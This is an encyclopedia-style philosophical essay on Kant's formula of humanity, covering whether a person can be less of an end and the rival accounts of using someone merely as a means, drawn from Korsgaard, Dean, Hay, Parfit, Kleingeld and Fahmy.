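# Treating persons as ends, and regarding someone as less of an end

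## Kant's formula and the words it uses

The formula of humanity is a moral principle that the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) published in 1785. It requires people to treat every person as an end and never merely as a means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, most philosophers who find Kant's ethics attractive do so because of this principle. Writers on medical research, the management of employees and criminal punishment have also appealed to it, as the encyclopedia's *Treating Persons as Means* notes. It looks like a principle of equality, since it covers every person and mentions no ranks, so anyone who suspects that some group counts for less than others might naturally turn to it. But it is hard to apply to that suspicion, because it isn't obvious how anybody could be an end to a lesser degree.

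The principle comes from Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, a short book that aims to find and establish the supreme principle of morality. Kant leaves the full list of duties for a later work. In the first two sections he starts from what he thinks ordinary people already believe about duty and works back to the principle behind those beliefs. He waits until the third and last section to ask whether the principle really binds anyone. Scholars cite the book by volume and page of the Prussian Academy edition, so 4:429 means volume 4, page 429.

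Kant thinks the supreme principle of morality has to be a categorical imperative, a command that holds whatever the person under it wants. "Don't lie" is categorical, whereas "Don't lie, if you want to keep your good name" is hypothetical, because it doesn't apply to anyone who doesn't care about a good name. Kant words the categorical imperative in several ways. The best known, at *Groundwork* 4:421, is to act only on principles that one could will as universal laws. The formula of humanity, at 4:429, is to use humanity, in oneself and in everyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". Kant regarded these as versions of a single law, though some scholars doubt that they are equivalent.

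### Maxims, ends and persons

A maxim is the principle on which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives its form as "I will do A in circumstances C in order to bring about E". For example, a woman might act on the maxim of hiring a mason when she needs walls built, in order to have somewhere to live. Kant's moral judgments are about maxims, so two people who give the same mason the same amount of money can be doing morally different things if one is paying his wages and the other is buying his silence.

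An end is what a person acts for, and a means is what she uses to get it. When a woman has a mason build her a house, the house is her end, and the bricks and the mason's skill are her means. Like most ends, the house does not exist yet, and she acts to bring it about. For Kant, the worth of such ends is relative, in that the house matters as an end because somebody wants it.

The mason is an end in another way. He already exists, so nobody has to bring him about, and his being an end limits what the woman may do to him while she pursues her house. At 4:437 Kant describes an end of this sort as one "never to be acted against". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a similar example from the Kant scholar Christine Korsgaard. People treat their own survival as an end by avoiding threats to it, such as fights with mobsters, rather than by setting out to produce it. In *The Formula of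 Humanity as an End in Itself*, the philosopher Richard Dean points out that if humanity were a good to produce, people would have to create as much of it as possible by having as many children as they could. Kant does not require this.

Kant calls a being that limits others in this way, whatever their goals are, an end in itself. *The Formula of Humanity* (McCarty 2014) instead explains the phrase by a chain of uses, in which A serves B, B serves C, and the end in itself is the last link, which serves nothing further. This explains why trading an end in itself for something useful is a mistake, like taking a new car from the devil in exchange for all future happiness. But happiness is also a last link, and it is something to bring about, so the idea of a limit matters more for Kant's formula.

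At 4:428 Kant divides the beings that nature produces into things, which lack reason and have only relative worth, as means, and persons, who are rational. So "humanity" refers to the rational nature in a person, not to the human species. God would also have this nature, as would rational beings on other planets, if there are any. Interpreters disagree about whether Kant means by this rational nature the power to set ends, the capacity for morality, or a will actually committed to morality.

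Kant draws the same line with the words price and dignity (4:434–435). What has a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while what has dignity has no equivalent. Skill and hard work have a market price. Wit and a lively imagination have what Kant calls an affective price, because people enjoy them even when they don't need them. Kant ascribes dignity to morality, and to humanity insofar as it is capable of morality. If a mason dies halfway through a job, someone else can replace him as a mason but not as a person, so it would be a mistake to reason that his death was no loss because another man can lay bricks just as well. The distinction doesn't settle whether dignity could come in higher and lower ranks.

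### What "merely" allows

A woman who pays a mason to build a wall uses him, and there is nothing wrong with that. Nearly everything people eat, wear or sit on reaches them through the use of somebody's abilities. Waiters and customers use each other to get tips and dinner. Without the word "merely", Kant's formula would condemn almost every human dealing. With it, Kant asks that the woman also treat the mason as an end while she uses him. She does so if he has freely taken up his trade and she pays the price they agreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a taxi driver with a horse. Both are means of transport, but only the driver has a humanity that the passenger must also respect.

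The formula forbids treating anyone merely as a means and requires treating everyone as an end. The requirement is more demanding than the prohibition, as Kant's examples show.

### The four examples

Kant had already applied the universal law version to four cases, and he returns to them at 4:429–430. Two concern duties to oneself, and two concern duties to others. Each pair has one perfect duty, which allows no exception for the sake of inclination, and one imperfect duty, which requires a person to adopt some end but leaves her latitude about when and how far to pursue it.

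Of Kant's four examples, the false promise is the clearest. A man who needs money borrows it by promising to repay it, knowing that he never will. Kant says the lender cannot possibly agree to this way of dealing with him. Commentators have explained that "cannot" in several ways, some in terms of consent and some in terms of sharing the borrower's end. On any of these accounts, the borrower violates the "never merely as a means" part of the formula. Kant adds that the same wrong is even plainer in assaults on people's freedom and property.

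Kant thinks suicide violates that part of the formula as well. He argues that a man who ends his life because misfortune has left him without hope uses a person, himself, merely as a means to keeping his condition bearable until life ends. This argument is much harder to accept. Dean admits that it is a stretch to call this using someone, and Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, declines to defend the prohibition at all. She asks why, if a person's humanity gives her the authority to decide which of her ends are worth pursuing, that authority should stop short of her own death. Kant leaves the related cases of amputation and of risking one's life to save it for a fuller treatment.

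The remaining two cases concern the other half of the formula. A man in comfortable circumstances neglects his talents because he prefers to enjoy himself. A prosperous man sees others struggling, wishes them no harm, and does nothing for them. Kant says that neglecting one's gifts could be consistent with *preserving* humanity as an end but fails to *further* it, so McCarty's description of the first man as using his own humanity merely as a means doesn't fit Kant's wording. Kant reasons similarly about help. Humanity could survive if nobody contributed to anyone's happiness and nobody deliberately took anything from it, but this would agree with humanity only in a negative sense. To treat others fully as ends, a person must, as far as possible, make their ends her own. The prosperous man therefore falls short even though he uses no one. This matters for unequal regard, a good deal of which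 consists in leaving people out without using them for anything.

In a footnote, Kant rejected the comparison that readers sometimes draw between his formula and the Golden Rule. He objected that "Don't do to others what you don't want done to you" includes no duties to oneself, excuses people from helping others if they would happily go without help in return, and gives a criminal an argument against the judge.

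### Kant's argument for the formula

The argument takes up about a page (4:428–429), and commentators have had to fill in a lot. Its steps run roughly as follows.

1. A categorical imperative must bind every rational being, whatever that being wants.
2. Ends that people adopt because they desire something have worth only relative to those desires. They can support hypothetical imperatives and nothing stronger.
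3. So if there is a categorical imperative, something must be an end for everyone, an end in itself.
4. The objects of desire do not qualify, since they would be worthless if nobody desired them. Nor do the desires themselves, which Kant thinks any rational being would rather be without. Nor do beings without reason, whose worth is only that of means.
5. Each human being necessarily thinks of her own existence as an end in itself.
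6. Every other rational being thinks of its existence in the same way, and on the same rational ground.
7. So rational nature is an end in itself for everyone, and everyone must treat it as one, in herself and in others.

Dean finds the argument fairly clear up to step 3 but finds the process of elimination in step 4 uncompelling. Kant gives no reason to think his list of candidates is complete, so the argument depends heavily on step 5. Dean points out that this step is false as a psychological claim, because people sometimes sacrifice their own rational nature for something they want. He reads it instead as a claim about what reason requires of them.

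Korsgaard's regress argument (1986) is an influential answer to why reason would require us to treat humanity as an end. People treat their ends as good, but those ends are mostly things they happen to want, and wanting a thing doesn't make it good. So an end must be good because a rational being has chosen it, and the power of rational choice, as the source of all other value, must itself have unconditional value. Timmermann (2006), in *Value without regress*, denies that Kant argues this way, and finds at 4:428 only a survey of candidates for an end that holds for everyone. Others attack the reasoning itself. Ridge (2005), in *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, compares it to the proof that because everything has a cause, there must be a first thing without one. If nothing has value until someone rationally values it, then humanity's value depends on that condition too. Samuel Kerstein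 objects (in McCarty's summary) that by the same logic anyone who regards something as evil would have to regard herself as evil.

Korsgaard now holds that people also confer the value they set on themselves, and she no longer relies on the general claim that the source of value must be valuable, on which Kerstein's objection depends. In her newer version, valuing a person is just treating that person's interests and choices as worth something, so someone who pursues her own ends just because they are hers is already valuing herself. This argument is more modest, and I think better, because it replaces a thesis about where all value comes from with an observation about what people do when they act.

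It still doesn't answer the best-known objection, which is that a woman might have to value her own humanity without having to value the mason's. People value their own intelligence or good looks without caring whether anyone else has them, and step 7 seems to move from "each values her own" to "each must value everyone's" without justification. Kant saw that step 6 needed support. He called it a postulate and promised to give the grounds for it in his third section, where he argues that anyone who thinks of a being as having reason and a will must also think of it as free. McCarty doubts that he ever kept the promise.

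The usual reply is that humanity is the wrong sort of thing to prize in oneself alone. Korsgaard compares it to citizenship. Someone who claims the right to vote because she is a citizen must grant other citizens the same right. Similarly, someone who expects others to respect her choices because she is a rational being claims a standing to which every other rational being is equally entitled. Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, likewise prefers to speak of humanity's status rather than its value. The reply works against anyone who makes a claim on others, but it works less well against someone who claims nothing and merely takes what she wants when she can.

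Dean closes the gap differently. Dean argues that a principle telling each person to treat her own humanity as an end and everyone else's as expendable would set people irreconcilably against one another, and nobody would recognise it as morality. So if morality exists, its end must be one that everyone can share. The argument openly assumes that morality exists, which is reasonable at this point in the *Groundwork*, where Kant assumes it too.

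Both replies give every rational being the same standing, and neither mentions a smaller share of it. Kant also draws a sharp line between persons, who have dignity, and things, which have a price. Yet people who complain of unequal regard seldom mean that others take them for things. A hospital might admit everyone and ask every patient's consent, but keep one group waiting longer because the staff care a little less whether those patients live. Nobody is using those patients or denying that they are persons. They seem to count as persons, but for less, and in Kant's terms only a price can be lowered. It is therefore unclear what it could mean to be less of an end.

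## What makes someone an end, and whether it can be lost

Kant says that rational nature makes someone an end, but people can be rational in several ways. A woman who plans a robbery is rational in that she has a goal and works out how to reach it, and also in that she understands why robbery is wrong and could call it off for that reason. If she does, she acts more rationally still, in Kant's view. Interpreters have taken each of these kinds of rationality to be what Kant means by "humanity". Nearly all adults can choose goals and can grasp what morality requires (the exceptions raise a separate problem). But some adults have no commitment to acting morally, so if humanity consists in that commitment, they are not ends in themselves.

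### The capacity to choose and the capacity for morality

Korsgaard and Allen Wood identify humanity with the capacity to set ends, or to choose goals for reasons. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant says that this capacity "is what characterizes humanity" (6:392). In his book on religion, he distinguishes three predispositions in human beings. Animality covers instincts such as self-preservation, humanity is the ability to set ends and organise them into a happy life, and personality is the ability to give oneself moral laws and be accountable for following them. If "humanity" has this sense in the formula, a person does not need any moral qualities to be an end.

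Kumar (2021), in *Kant on the Ground of Human Dignity*, collects the objections to this reading. Kant rests dignity on morality, but people set immoral ends as well as moral ones. Kant also thinks that people who use reason to pursue happiness often come to hate reason because it serves that purpose badly, so he is unlikely to have thought that we esteem reason for setting such ends. Dean points out that wherever Kant connects humanity with setting ends in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he goes on to mention a duty to become morally better, which he also derives from humanity. It is hard to see how he could derive that duty if humanity were only the power to choose.

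Henry Allison, Jens Timmermann and Barbara Herman identify humanity with the capacity for morality. Allison defines this as the capacity to recognise and obey the categorical imperative, which a robber has even while breaking in. The main evidence is the phrase "insofar as it is capable of morality" in Kant's remark on dignity at *Groundwork* 4:435. Kumar objects that the remark also attributes dignity to morality itself, so the capacity can't be the whole ground of dignity. This objection matters little to the question of which people are ends, because Kant can attribute dignity both to morality and to everyone capable of it. Paul Guyer instead identifies humanity with freedom, citing Kant's remark in a lecture that a human being's inner value rests on having his own will. Guyer's view is close to Korsgaard's if he means freedom to choose anything at all, and close to Allison's if he means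 freedom to follow the moral law.

At 4:440 Kant rests dignity on a capacity that the vicious have too, although the passage at first looks worse for all of these views. He ascribes dignity to the person who fulfils all his duties, which seems to leave out everybody else. But he then explains that such a person has dignity because he gives himself the law he obeys, and he ends the paragraph by saying that the dignity of humanity consists in the *capacity* to give universal law, provided that one is also subject to it.

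### Humanity as a good will

Dean takes humanity to be a good will, meaning the will of someone committed to morality. The commitment doesn't have to be perfect. A father who loses his temper with his children can have a good will if he puts moral principles above his inclinations and tries to live by them, but a con man who never considers morality doesn't have one.

The *Groundwork* opens with the claim that only a good will is good without qualification (4:393), and Kant later says that only humanity is an end in itself. Dean, in *Glasgow's Conception of Kantian Humanity*, argues that these are the same claim. An end in itself has value for everyone, whatever they want. Only differences in what people want could make it valuable in some circumstances but not others, so it must be valuable in all circumstances, which is what "good without qualification" means. Conversely, if something is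 valuable in all circumstances, its value can't depend on anyone's wants, so it is an end for everyone. Dean concludes that humanity and a good will are the same thing.

Joshua Glasgow accepts that whatever is good without qualification is an end in itself, but he denies that every end in itself is good without qualification. On his view, calling something good means that we want to preserve it, promote it or bring it about. An end in itself instead has moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake and others can wrong it. Dean replies that Kant uses the German word *Wert* (value or worth) for both a good will and humanity, and that he often describes humanity as an ideal to strive for.

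Dean is right about the word, but Kant's opening pages support Glasgow's distinction. Kant denies there that intelligence and courage are good without qualification, because a bad person can misuse them. A cool head makes a scoundrel more dangerous. The power of choice isn't good without qualification either, since the scoundrel uses it in everything he does, but that doesn't settle whether anyone may kill him or lie to him. In a review of Dean's 2006 book, *The Value of Humanity in Kant's Moral Theory*, Frierson says that the capacity for choice always demands respect but is not always good, because people can use it for evil.

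Dean also has to explain why Kant wrote "capable of morality" at 4:435 if he meant people who are actually moral. Dean answers that "capable" and the German *fähig* often refer to an ability that someone has shown, as when we call a surgeon capable. He also points out that Kant is praising a moral attitude in the surrounding paragraph, and argues that if an unused capacity for morality already had the highest value, nobody would have a reason to develop it. But a capacity can give its owner a claim on others and still be worth using well. A citizen has a right to vote even if she votes carelessly, though it would be better if she voted with care.

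The hardest text for Dean is the passage leading up to the formula, where Kant separates persons from things (4:428). Kant says there that persons are ends because "their nature already marks them out" as such, and he mentions nothing that they have done. *Humanity as an Idea, as an Ideal, and as an End in Itself* (Dean 2013) answers this sort of worry by making the formula even less directly about actual people. It takes "humanity" in the formula to mean an idea of perfected reason and virtue, which reason produces without help from experience. On this view, moral duties towards actual people come later, when we apply the principle, and Kant's ethics doesn't start from the claim that every individual we meet is an end. This is an ingenious explanation of how a principle of pure reason can mention humanity at all, but it leaves the protection of actual people to the later steps.

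Denis (2010), in *Humanity, Obligation, and the Good Will*, argues that these steps don't lead to Kant's position. Dean might be able to grant rights to all or most human beings, but Kant grounds a person's rights in that person's own humanity. The innate right to freedom, for example, belongs to every human being by virtue of his humanity (6:237). Denis adds that if a bad man has humanity in his person, humanity cannot be a good will.

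### Could virtue decide who counts?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant held that the self-governing reason in each person gives decisive grounds for regarding everyone as equal in worth. If only people with a good will are ends, those grounds are lost, and the formula no longer directly protects every adult. Someone who already believed that some group was full of liars and thieves would then have a Kantian excuse for caring less about its members.

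Dean rejects these conclusions and gives several reasons to treat nearly everyone as an end. Good wills are not so rare, according to the abstract of his early study *What We Should Treat as an End in Itself*. Nobody can be sure who lacks one, so we should presume that people are ends, much as a court presumes that a defendant is innocent. He also argues that a vicious person has everything she needs to acquire a good will, so nobody should hinder her. Finally, he takes moral rules to be those that a union of people with good wills would agree on. Most of them would care how others treat creatures without a good will, so they would prohibit mistreating animals and, by the same reasoning, vicious people.

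Frierson finds these arguments insufficient. Evidence can overturn a presumption, and Kant thinks that we can sometimes tell that someone is evil. If respect is due only to good wills, we also have a reason to look for that evidence. According to the argument from reform, the vicious person's harmless wishes matter only because respecting them might improve her, but Kant denies that we have a duty to perfect other people (6:386). Also, if outside influences can affect whether she reforms, well-chosen lies and threats might work better than leaving her alone. If we appeal to the union instead, her protection depends on whether good people happen to care about her.

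Frierson's best objection uses Dean's own theory of value against him. Dean holds that, for Kant, to say that something has value is just to say how reason requires us to treat it. If reason requires us to treat every minimally rational person as an end, then every such person is an end, and Dean's opponents are right. If reason requires only something weaker, then vicious people are owed less, which Dean wants to deny. Fasoro (2019), in *Humanity as a Duty to Oneself*, endorses Dean's reading, but most commentators don't, and both the texts and the consequences support them.

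### Respect without dignity

The good-will reading does explain why Kant often speaks of people losing their dignity, which the other readings tend to pass over. He says that a liar "annihilates his dignity as a human being" (6:429). Hay (2012), in *Respect-Worthiness and Dignity*, takes this literally but holds that everyone must still respect the liar, because respect and dignity rest on different features. On her view, people are ends in themselves, and so must be respected, because they can set and pursue ends according to reason. They have dignity only insofar as they act morally, so they can have more or less of it.

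Hay matches these to two kinds of respect that the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to someone's standing as a person when deciding how to treat her. Appraisal respect is esteem for her character or conduct. Someone can lose appraisal respect by lying, but she can't forfeit recognition respect, which doesn't come in degrees.

Hay's example is Tralala, a young woman in a short story from Hubert Selby's *Last Exit to Brooklyn*. Tralala trades sex for cigarettes and cinema tickets, then helps to rob drunken soldiers, and laughs at and spits on a sobbing man whom her friends have beaten half to death. She starts drinking constantly and loses nearly everything. At the end of the story, a group of men rape her. Hay thinks Tralala has lost something of great value, and also that nothing she did or could do would justify what the men did to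 her. Most people would agree with both judgments, and Hay's distinction explains how both can be true.

Hay's reading fits Kant's wording less well, as Hay admits. Kant writes that "humanity itself is a dignity" (6:462) and infers from this that we must respect other people. Elsewhere he says that rational creatures are ends by virtue of their personality (5:87), but on Hay's scheme personality should give them dignity rather than make them ends. Hay also has to explain why everyone must respect the capacity to set ends if it doesn't have the highest value. Hay answers that this capacity makes moral action possible. Unlike Dean's argument from reform, this doesn't depend on any prospect that the person will improve, but it bases respect for her on the value of something she may never do.

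A simpler solution keeps Hay's distinction and lets Kant use "dignity" in two senses. *'True dignity' and 'respect-worthiness'* distinguishes an "entitled" dignity, which people have because they are capable of morality, from a "true" dignity, which they must earn by being moral. This makes sense of both 4:435 and 4:440. But the paper also claims that the condition for becoming worthy of respect is the same as the condition for realising one's true dignity. That brings back the earlier problem, unless "respect" here means only esteem.

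### Throwing oneself away

In his lectures on ethics, Kant speaks of a man who lets others treat him as a thing and so "throws away the worth of his manhood". Elsewhere he goes further, suggesting that others may then treat such a person as they please. This sounds as if someone could forfeit being an end by acting badly enough.

Bunch (2014) argues in *Throwing Oneself Away* that people who throw away their humanity still have it. On this view, humanity authorises people to claim respect, and they throw it away by refusing or failing to make that claim. Others then have no choice but to treat them as things, and can do so without disrespecting the humanity in them. The account works well for a flatterer who begs his employer to order him about, since it's difficult to defer to the judgment of a man who won't give one. But it works badly for people who say nothing because they are afraid,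 or because others have taught them that they have no claims to make. Kant says that a man must acknowledge the dignity of humanity in every other human being (6:462), and he doesn't make this depend on their claiming respect.

Kant gives the state the power to lower a criminal's standing. He says in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:329–330) that everyone in a state has at least the dignity of a citizen, except someone who has lost it through his own crime. The state may keep such a man alive and make him a mere tool of another's choice, owned by the state or by another citizen. His owner may sell him and use his labour as the owner likes, but may not kill him, maim him or put him to shameful uses. Only a court's verdict can reduce anyone to this condition.

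A page later (6:331), Kant says that no one may ever treat a human being merely as a means to someone else's purposes. Innate personality protects even a criminal from this, although he can lose his *civil* personality, meaning his legal standing as a citizen. It is still hard to see how an owner who can sell a man is treating him as an end. Kant limits what the owner may do, so he doesn't class the convict entirely as a thing. But the convict's condition is close to slavery, and the principle at 6:331 is a good reason to reject it.

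Kant is clearer about vice in general. Dean has cited 6:463, where Kant says that a vicious man makes himself unworthy of respect by his deeds. But in the same sentence Kant says that we still may not deny him all respect as a human being. He infers that some punishments dishonour humanity itself, such as quartering a man, having dogs tear him apart, or cutting off his nose and ears.

### An unrepentant murderer

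Suppose a court convicts a man of murder. He is sane, he admits the killing, and he says he would do it again. The state may lock him up, and anyone may refuse to give him a gun. Both are compatible with his being an end because, as Frierson explains, we have to respect a person's choices only when doing so is consistent with respecting everyone else's capacity for choice. People may also think very badly of him. But nobody may torture him to make him give up his evil intentions. Kant believed that justice required a murderer's death, but he insisted that even the execution be free of abuse (6:333). He also said that a court would reject with contempt a proposal to spare condemned criminals who agreed to dangerous medical experiments, because justice that can be bought is no longer justice (6:332).

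Interpreters who base humanity on a capacity can accept all these limits. However, if the murderer is a psychopath who cannot grasp moral reasons at all, Allison's account may exclude him, but Korsgaard's and Hay's still include him because he can set ends. Hay chose such a minimal capacity partly because it is almost impossible to lose short of brain death.

Dean's arguments protect the murderer less securely than Korsgaard's or Hay's. Suppose he is in pain with a week to live, and a guard wants to withhold his morphine because he thinks the murderer doesn't deserve it. The presumption that the murderer has a good will doesn't help, since he has told everyone that he has none, and he has almost no time to reform. The only objection left on Dean's view is that decent people would mind, whereas on Korsgaard's or Hay's view the guard wrongs the murderer himself.

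The case is harder if the murderer's illness is curable and he and a nurse need the same operation. Frierson worries that on Dean's account even the innocent choices of someone with a bad will carry no weight against the choices of someone with a good one. If so, the nurse would go first simply because she is the better person. On the capacity readings her virtue gives her no priority, provided that people with more of the capacity don't count for more, which is a separate difficulty. Kant says at 6:463 that we may not deny the murderer all respect, but this leaves open whether his claim to the operation is as strong as hers.

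## Using people merely as means, and other ways of not treating them as ends

A guard who withholds morphine from a dying murderer fails to treat him as an end, without using him for anything. But the best-known words of Kant's formula concern means, and most commentators have tried to say when one person uses another *merely* as a means. They usually start from Kant's example of a false promise to repay a loan, to which the lender "cannot possibly" agree, and treat consent as the test. But Kant doesn't say whether the lender must actually agree or only be able to agree, or what exactly he would be agreeing to.

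### Four consent tests

The simplest test is whether the person actually agrees. On this reading, a woman who uses a mason uses him merely as a means if and only if he hasn't consented to her using him in that way for that end. Kant often writes as if this were his view. In a transcript of lectures from the months when he was writing the *Groundwork*, he says that a servant under contract must be an end too, and adds, "He must also will it." Consent gained by trickery shouldn't count, but the test can easily require genuine consent.

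Two other cases are harder for the test. A jogger collapses and stops breathing, and a passer-by gives her CPR. She is unconscious and can't consent, so the test seems to imply that he wrongs her by saving her life. The other case comes from the Kant scholar Pauline Kleingeld, in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*. A genocidal dictator subjects members of the ethnic group she is destroying to dangerous medical experiments. One of them is a utilitarian, who thinks that the right act is whichever does the most good overall. He consents because he believes the results will help enough people to justify his agony. The dictator would have experimented on him whatever he said, so it would be odd to conclude that she uses all her victims merely as means except him.

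Perhaps, then, what matters is whether people *could* rationally consent. Derek Parfit reads Kant this way in *What We Could Rationally Will* (2002). He asks us to imagine a woman who wants to know whether Grey committed a murder. Her friend knows that he did, but also knows that if she found out, she couldn't hide it from Grey, who would kill her too. So the friend lies to her. The friend couldn't ask for her consent without spoiling the lie, but she would have consented if she could. Parfit thinks the lie is as innocent as the lies people tell to arrange a surprise party.

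His test also works where people's interests conflict. Suppose rescuers can save either one woman's leg or the life of a stranger, Black. The woman could rationally choose to keep her leg, but she could also rationally choose that Black be saved, because dying is much worse than losing a leg. Black, who is young, couldn't rationally agree to die for someone else's leg. So saving Black is the only act that both could rationally accept, whether or not the woman does accept it. This reasoning assumes that people often have enough reason either to favour themselves or to do what is best impartially. If it were rational only to favour oneself, there would be no act that both women could rationally accept.

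In one of Parfit's cases, a runaway train is about to kill five people. White is standing on a bridge above the track, and a bystander could open a trapdoor so that she falls and her body sets off the train's automatic brake. Parfit argues that White could rationally jump to save the five, and therefore that she could rationally consent to being dropped. Surprisingly, then, the act passes the test even if she would refuse. Parfit grants that it may still be wrong, but he thinks Kant's formula would not explain why.

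Parfit worries that "she could have consented" might excuse almost anything. A rapist can't defend himself by saying that his victim could rationally have agreed to sex. So Parfit asks whether people could rationally have consented in advance, with no right to change their minds later. Hardly anyone could rationally agree to sex on those terms. But patients before anaesthetics could rationally agree to surgery on those terms, because they knew that pain would distort their judgment. Parfit says that losing a leg differs from rape, since a change of mind wouldn't make the loss much worse. But it's doubtful that dying because a stranger has decided to drop you through a trapdoor is more like losing a leg than like rape.

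Kleingeld also finds no passage in which Kant excuses killing, theft or false promises on the grounds that the victim could rationally have agreed. Some versions of the test count people as rationally consenting to whatever their duties require. She later argued that these versions would allow people to steal from rich misers, who have a duty to help the poor. Kant condemned theft without any such exception.

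Korsgaard takes "cannot possibly" more literally. If the lender saw through the false promise, he could only pretend to accept it as a promise. So he can't agree to the borrower's action, because of the kind of action it is. This is why Korsgaard thinks that coercion and deception are the most basic wrongs to others. But suppose that a surgeon kills a healthy man and uses his organs to save five patients. Nothing about the action prevents a very altruistic man from agreeing to it, so on Korsgaard's test the surgeon doesn't use his victim merely as a means, even if the victim would have refused. Kant would hardly have accepted this, since he condemned even removing one's own tooth to transplant it into someone else's mouth.

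The philosopher Onora O'Neill looks instead at the agent's maxim, and holds that someone who acts on a maxim the other person can't also adopt uses that person merely as a means. This covers the surgeon, but O'Neill applies it to everyone an action affects. Suppose a swimmer is drowning and shouts for help, and a man on the bank does nothing because his maxim is never to help anyone. The swimmer can't adopt that maxim, so on O'Neill's view the man uses her merely as a means, even though, like the prosperous man in Kant's own example, he isn't using anyone.

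### Kleingeld's condition

These tests all concern the person on the receiving end, who agrees, or could agree, or couldn't. Kleingeld looks at the reasoning of the person who uses her. In her 2020 paper she holds that an agent uses someone merely as a means if and only if

1. the agent uses him as a means to realise her own ends,
2. without making this use conditional on his consent as a matter of moral principle,
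3. where "consent" means his genuine and actual consent to her using him, in that particular manner, as a means to her end.

Whether you are using another person depends on the part that person plays in your plan. Kleingeld imagines a woman at a music festival who sits down in the dark on what she takes to be a large bag, to keep out of the mud. It is really a man in a drunken coma. On this view she isn't using him, because her plan is to sit on a bag, though an onlooker might say that she is using him as a seat. The passer-by in the park doesn't use the jogger either, because his end is to save her life and his means is CPR. Kleingeld suspects that the case has seemed difficult partly because two influential translators, H. J. Paton and Lewis White Beck, wrote "treat" where Kant's German has "use".

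Under the condition "as a matter of moral principle", the dictator uses her willing victim merely as a means, like the rest, because his consent makes no difference to what she does. The same is true if she takes only willing victims because that amuses her, since she would take the ones who protest most loudly if she felt like it. The surgeon and the bystander at the trapdoor use people without asking them, so they violate the prohibition. The man on the bank doesn't, because he uses nobody. He fails to treat the swimmer as an end, which is how Kant classifies this kind of wrong.

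But suppose a man searches the parks for collapsed joggers because he wants to become famous for saving lives, and would leave them to die if saving them did nothing for his fame. When he gives a jogger CPR, he uses her merely as a means, yet nobody thinks he should have left her there. Kleingeld compares him to Kant's shopkeeper (4:397), who charges children the fair price out of self-interest. Both men act on wrong maxims, but the shopkeeper's pricing is what duty requires, and it's still permissible for the would-be hero to give CPR.

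This raises the question of how a test for maxims can show that any act is wrong. Kleingeld (2024), in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, argues that an act is strictly wrong if people can perform it *only* by using someone merely as a means. A surgeon can't take organs from an unsuspecting patient without using the patient merely as a means, whatever his further motives. The would-be hero, by contrast, could have given CPR out of concern for the jogger.

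Another objection to a test for maxims is that it might excuse careless people. Irina Schumski raised the case of a man who believes that a woman consents to sex although he should see from her discomfort that she doesn't. Kleingeld replies that the agent is responsible for obtaining genuine consent, so his belief doesn't excuse him if he is to blame for it. A medical researcher who takes every care does nothing wrong if the test subject's identical twin secretly signs the form instead. Kleingeld also argues that sweatshop workers don't genuinely consent when they have no other way to meet their basic needs and the owner takes advantage of this.

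### Duties that consent doesn't lift

Fahmy (2022), in *Never Merely as a Means*, thinks the consent accounts go wrong by generalizing from a single example, that of a borrower and a lender. The borrower has a duty not to take the lender's money, and the lender can release him from it by agreeing to a loan. The legal theorist Victor Tadros calls such duties consent-sensitive. Most duties about other people's property and bodies are consent-sensitive, which is why consent makes the difference between surgery and battery. Other duties are consent-insensitive, meaning the other person's agreement neither creates nor removes them.

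Sometimes an agent doesn't need consent. An officer can make a lawful arrest without asking the suspect, and the passer-by in the park can try to save the jogger's life without asking her. Fahmy argues that the passer-by does use the jogger, since he can't achieve his end of saving her life without her. If "use" is narrow enough to exclude the jogger, Fahmy argues, it also excludes the owner of a shopping bag that a thief takes from an unlocked car. The thief may never think about the owner, yet Kant includes attacks on people's property among his examples of using them merely as means (4:430).

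The philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil gives a more ordinary example. Someone looks out of the window to see whether people in the street are wearing coats, so that she knows whether to wear one. She uses them without asking them, but it's hard to believe that she wrongs them.

Fahmy also argues that consent sometimes isn't enough. Adapting an idea from Tadros, she holds that if it would be wrong for a person to do something to herself for a certain purpose, it would be wrong for someone else to do it to her for that purpose, even if she agreed. Kant thinks people can't release themselves from duties to themselves, since they wouldn't be bound at all if they could (6:417). He counts killing oneself and servility as violations of these duties. Fahmy infers that someone who kills a person for his own purposes, or ridicules her, still uses her merely as a means even if she consents. She allows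 for exceptions, mentioning Kant's question about a man bitten by a rabid dog who kills himself because he fears he will harm others in his madness (6:423–424).

Fahmy therefore proposes that X uses Y merely as a means if and only if X uses Y as a means and thereby violates a duty that X owes to Y, whether or not consent could have lifted that duty. Looking at the pedestrians' coats violates no such duty (unless people in public have some unusual claim to privacy), and neither does giving CPR. The drawback is that we have to know what we owe people before we can tell whether we are using them merely as means. Fahmy accepts this and points out that wrongful coercion works the same way, because we can't tell whether a threat wrongs someone without knowing the rights of both sides. But then we can't use the prohibition to work out which ways of using people are wrong. Fahmy instead derives the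 duties from the requirement to treat people as ends.

Kleingeld answers some of this. She says that a thief who takes my bag uses me, just as he would if he took my kidney, because the bag belongs to me. The jogger's rescuer may presume that someone who suddenly collapses wants to go on living, unless there is evidence to the contrary, such as a living will. But the would-be hero can't presume that the jogger would agree to his posting pictures of her unconscious with his hands on her chest. Kleingeld also says that it's wrong to ask people to agree to something they ought not to agree to, and that their agreement doesn't free the person who asked from responsibility.

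The reply about theft is convincing, and the presumption seems reasonable. The police are harder to fit into Kleingeld's account. She says that for Kant the coercion of a just state rests partly on its citizens' actual consent to its laws, but a visitor whom the police arrest has consented to none of them. Her earlier suggestion works better. An officer who arrests an escaped convict isn't using him, because holding him to the law is the officer's aim rather than a means to some other aim, whereas an officer who frames an innocent man to prevent a riot is using him. Kleingeld's reply doesn't address the pedestrians. She could say that people who go out in public accept that others will look at them, but it seems more natural to say that nobody needs their consent to look.

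Fahmy's argument about killing depends on the duty not to kill oneself, which many people reject. Her argument about disrespect is stronger, at least when it concerns people who have learned to put up with disrespect. Suppose a servant agrees to let his employer's guests make fun of him because he thinks a man in his position has no right to object. The employer may have made sure he agreed, and may even have done so on principle, but the servant's low opinion of his own claims can't make the joke acceptable. Kleingeld could agree that the employer wrongs him by failing to treat him as an end, but her account would then rely mostly on the requirement to treat people as ends.

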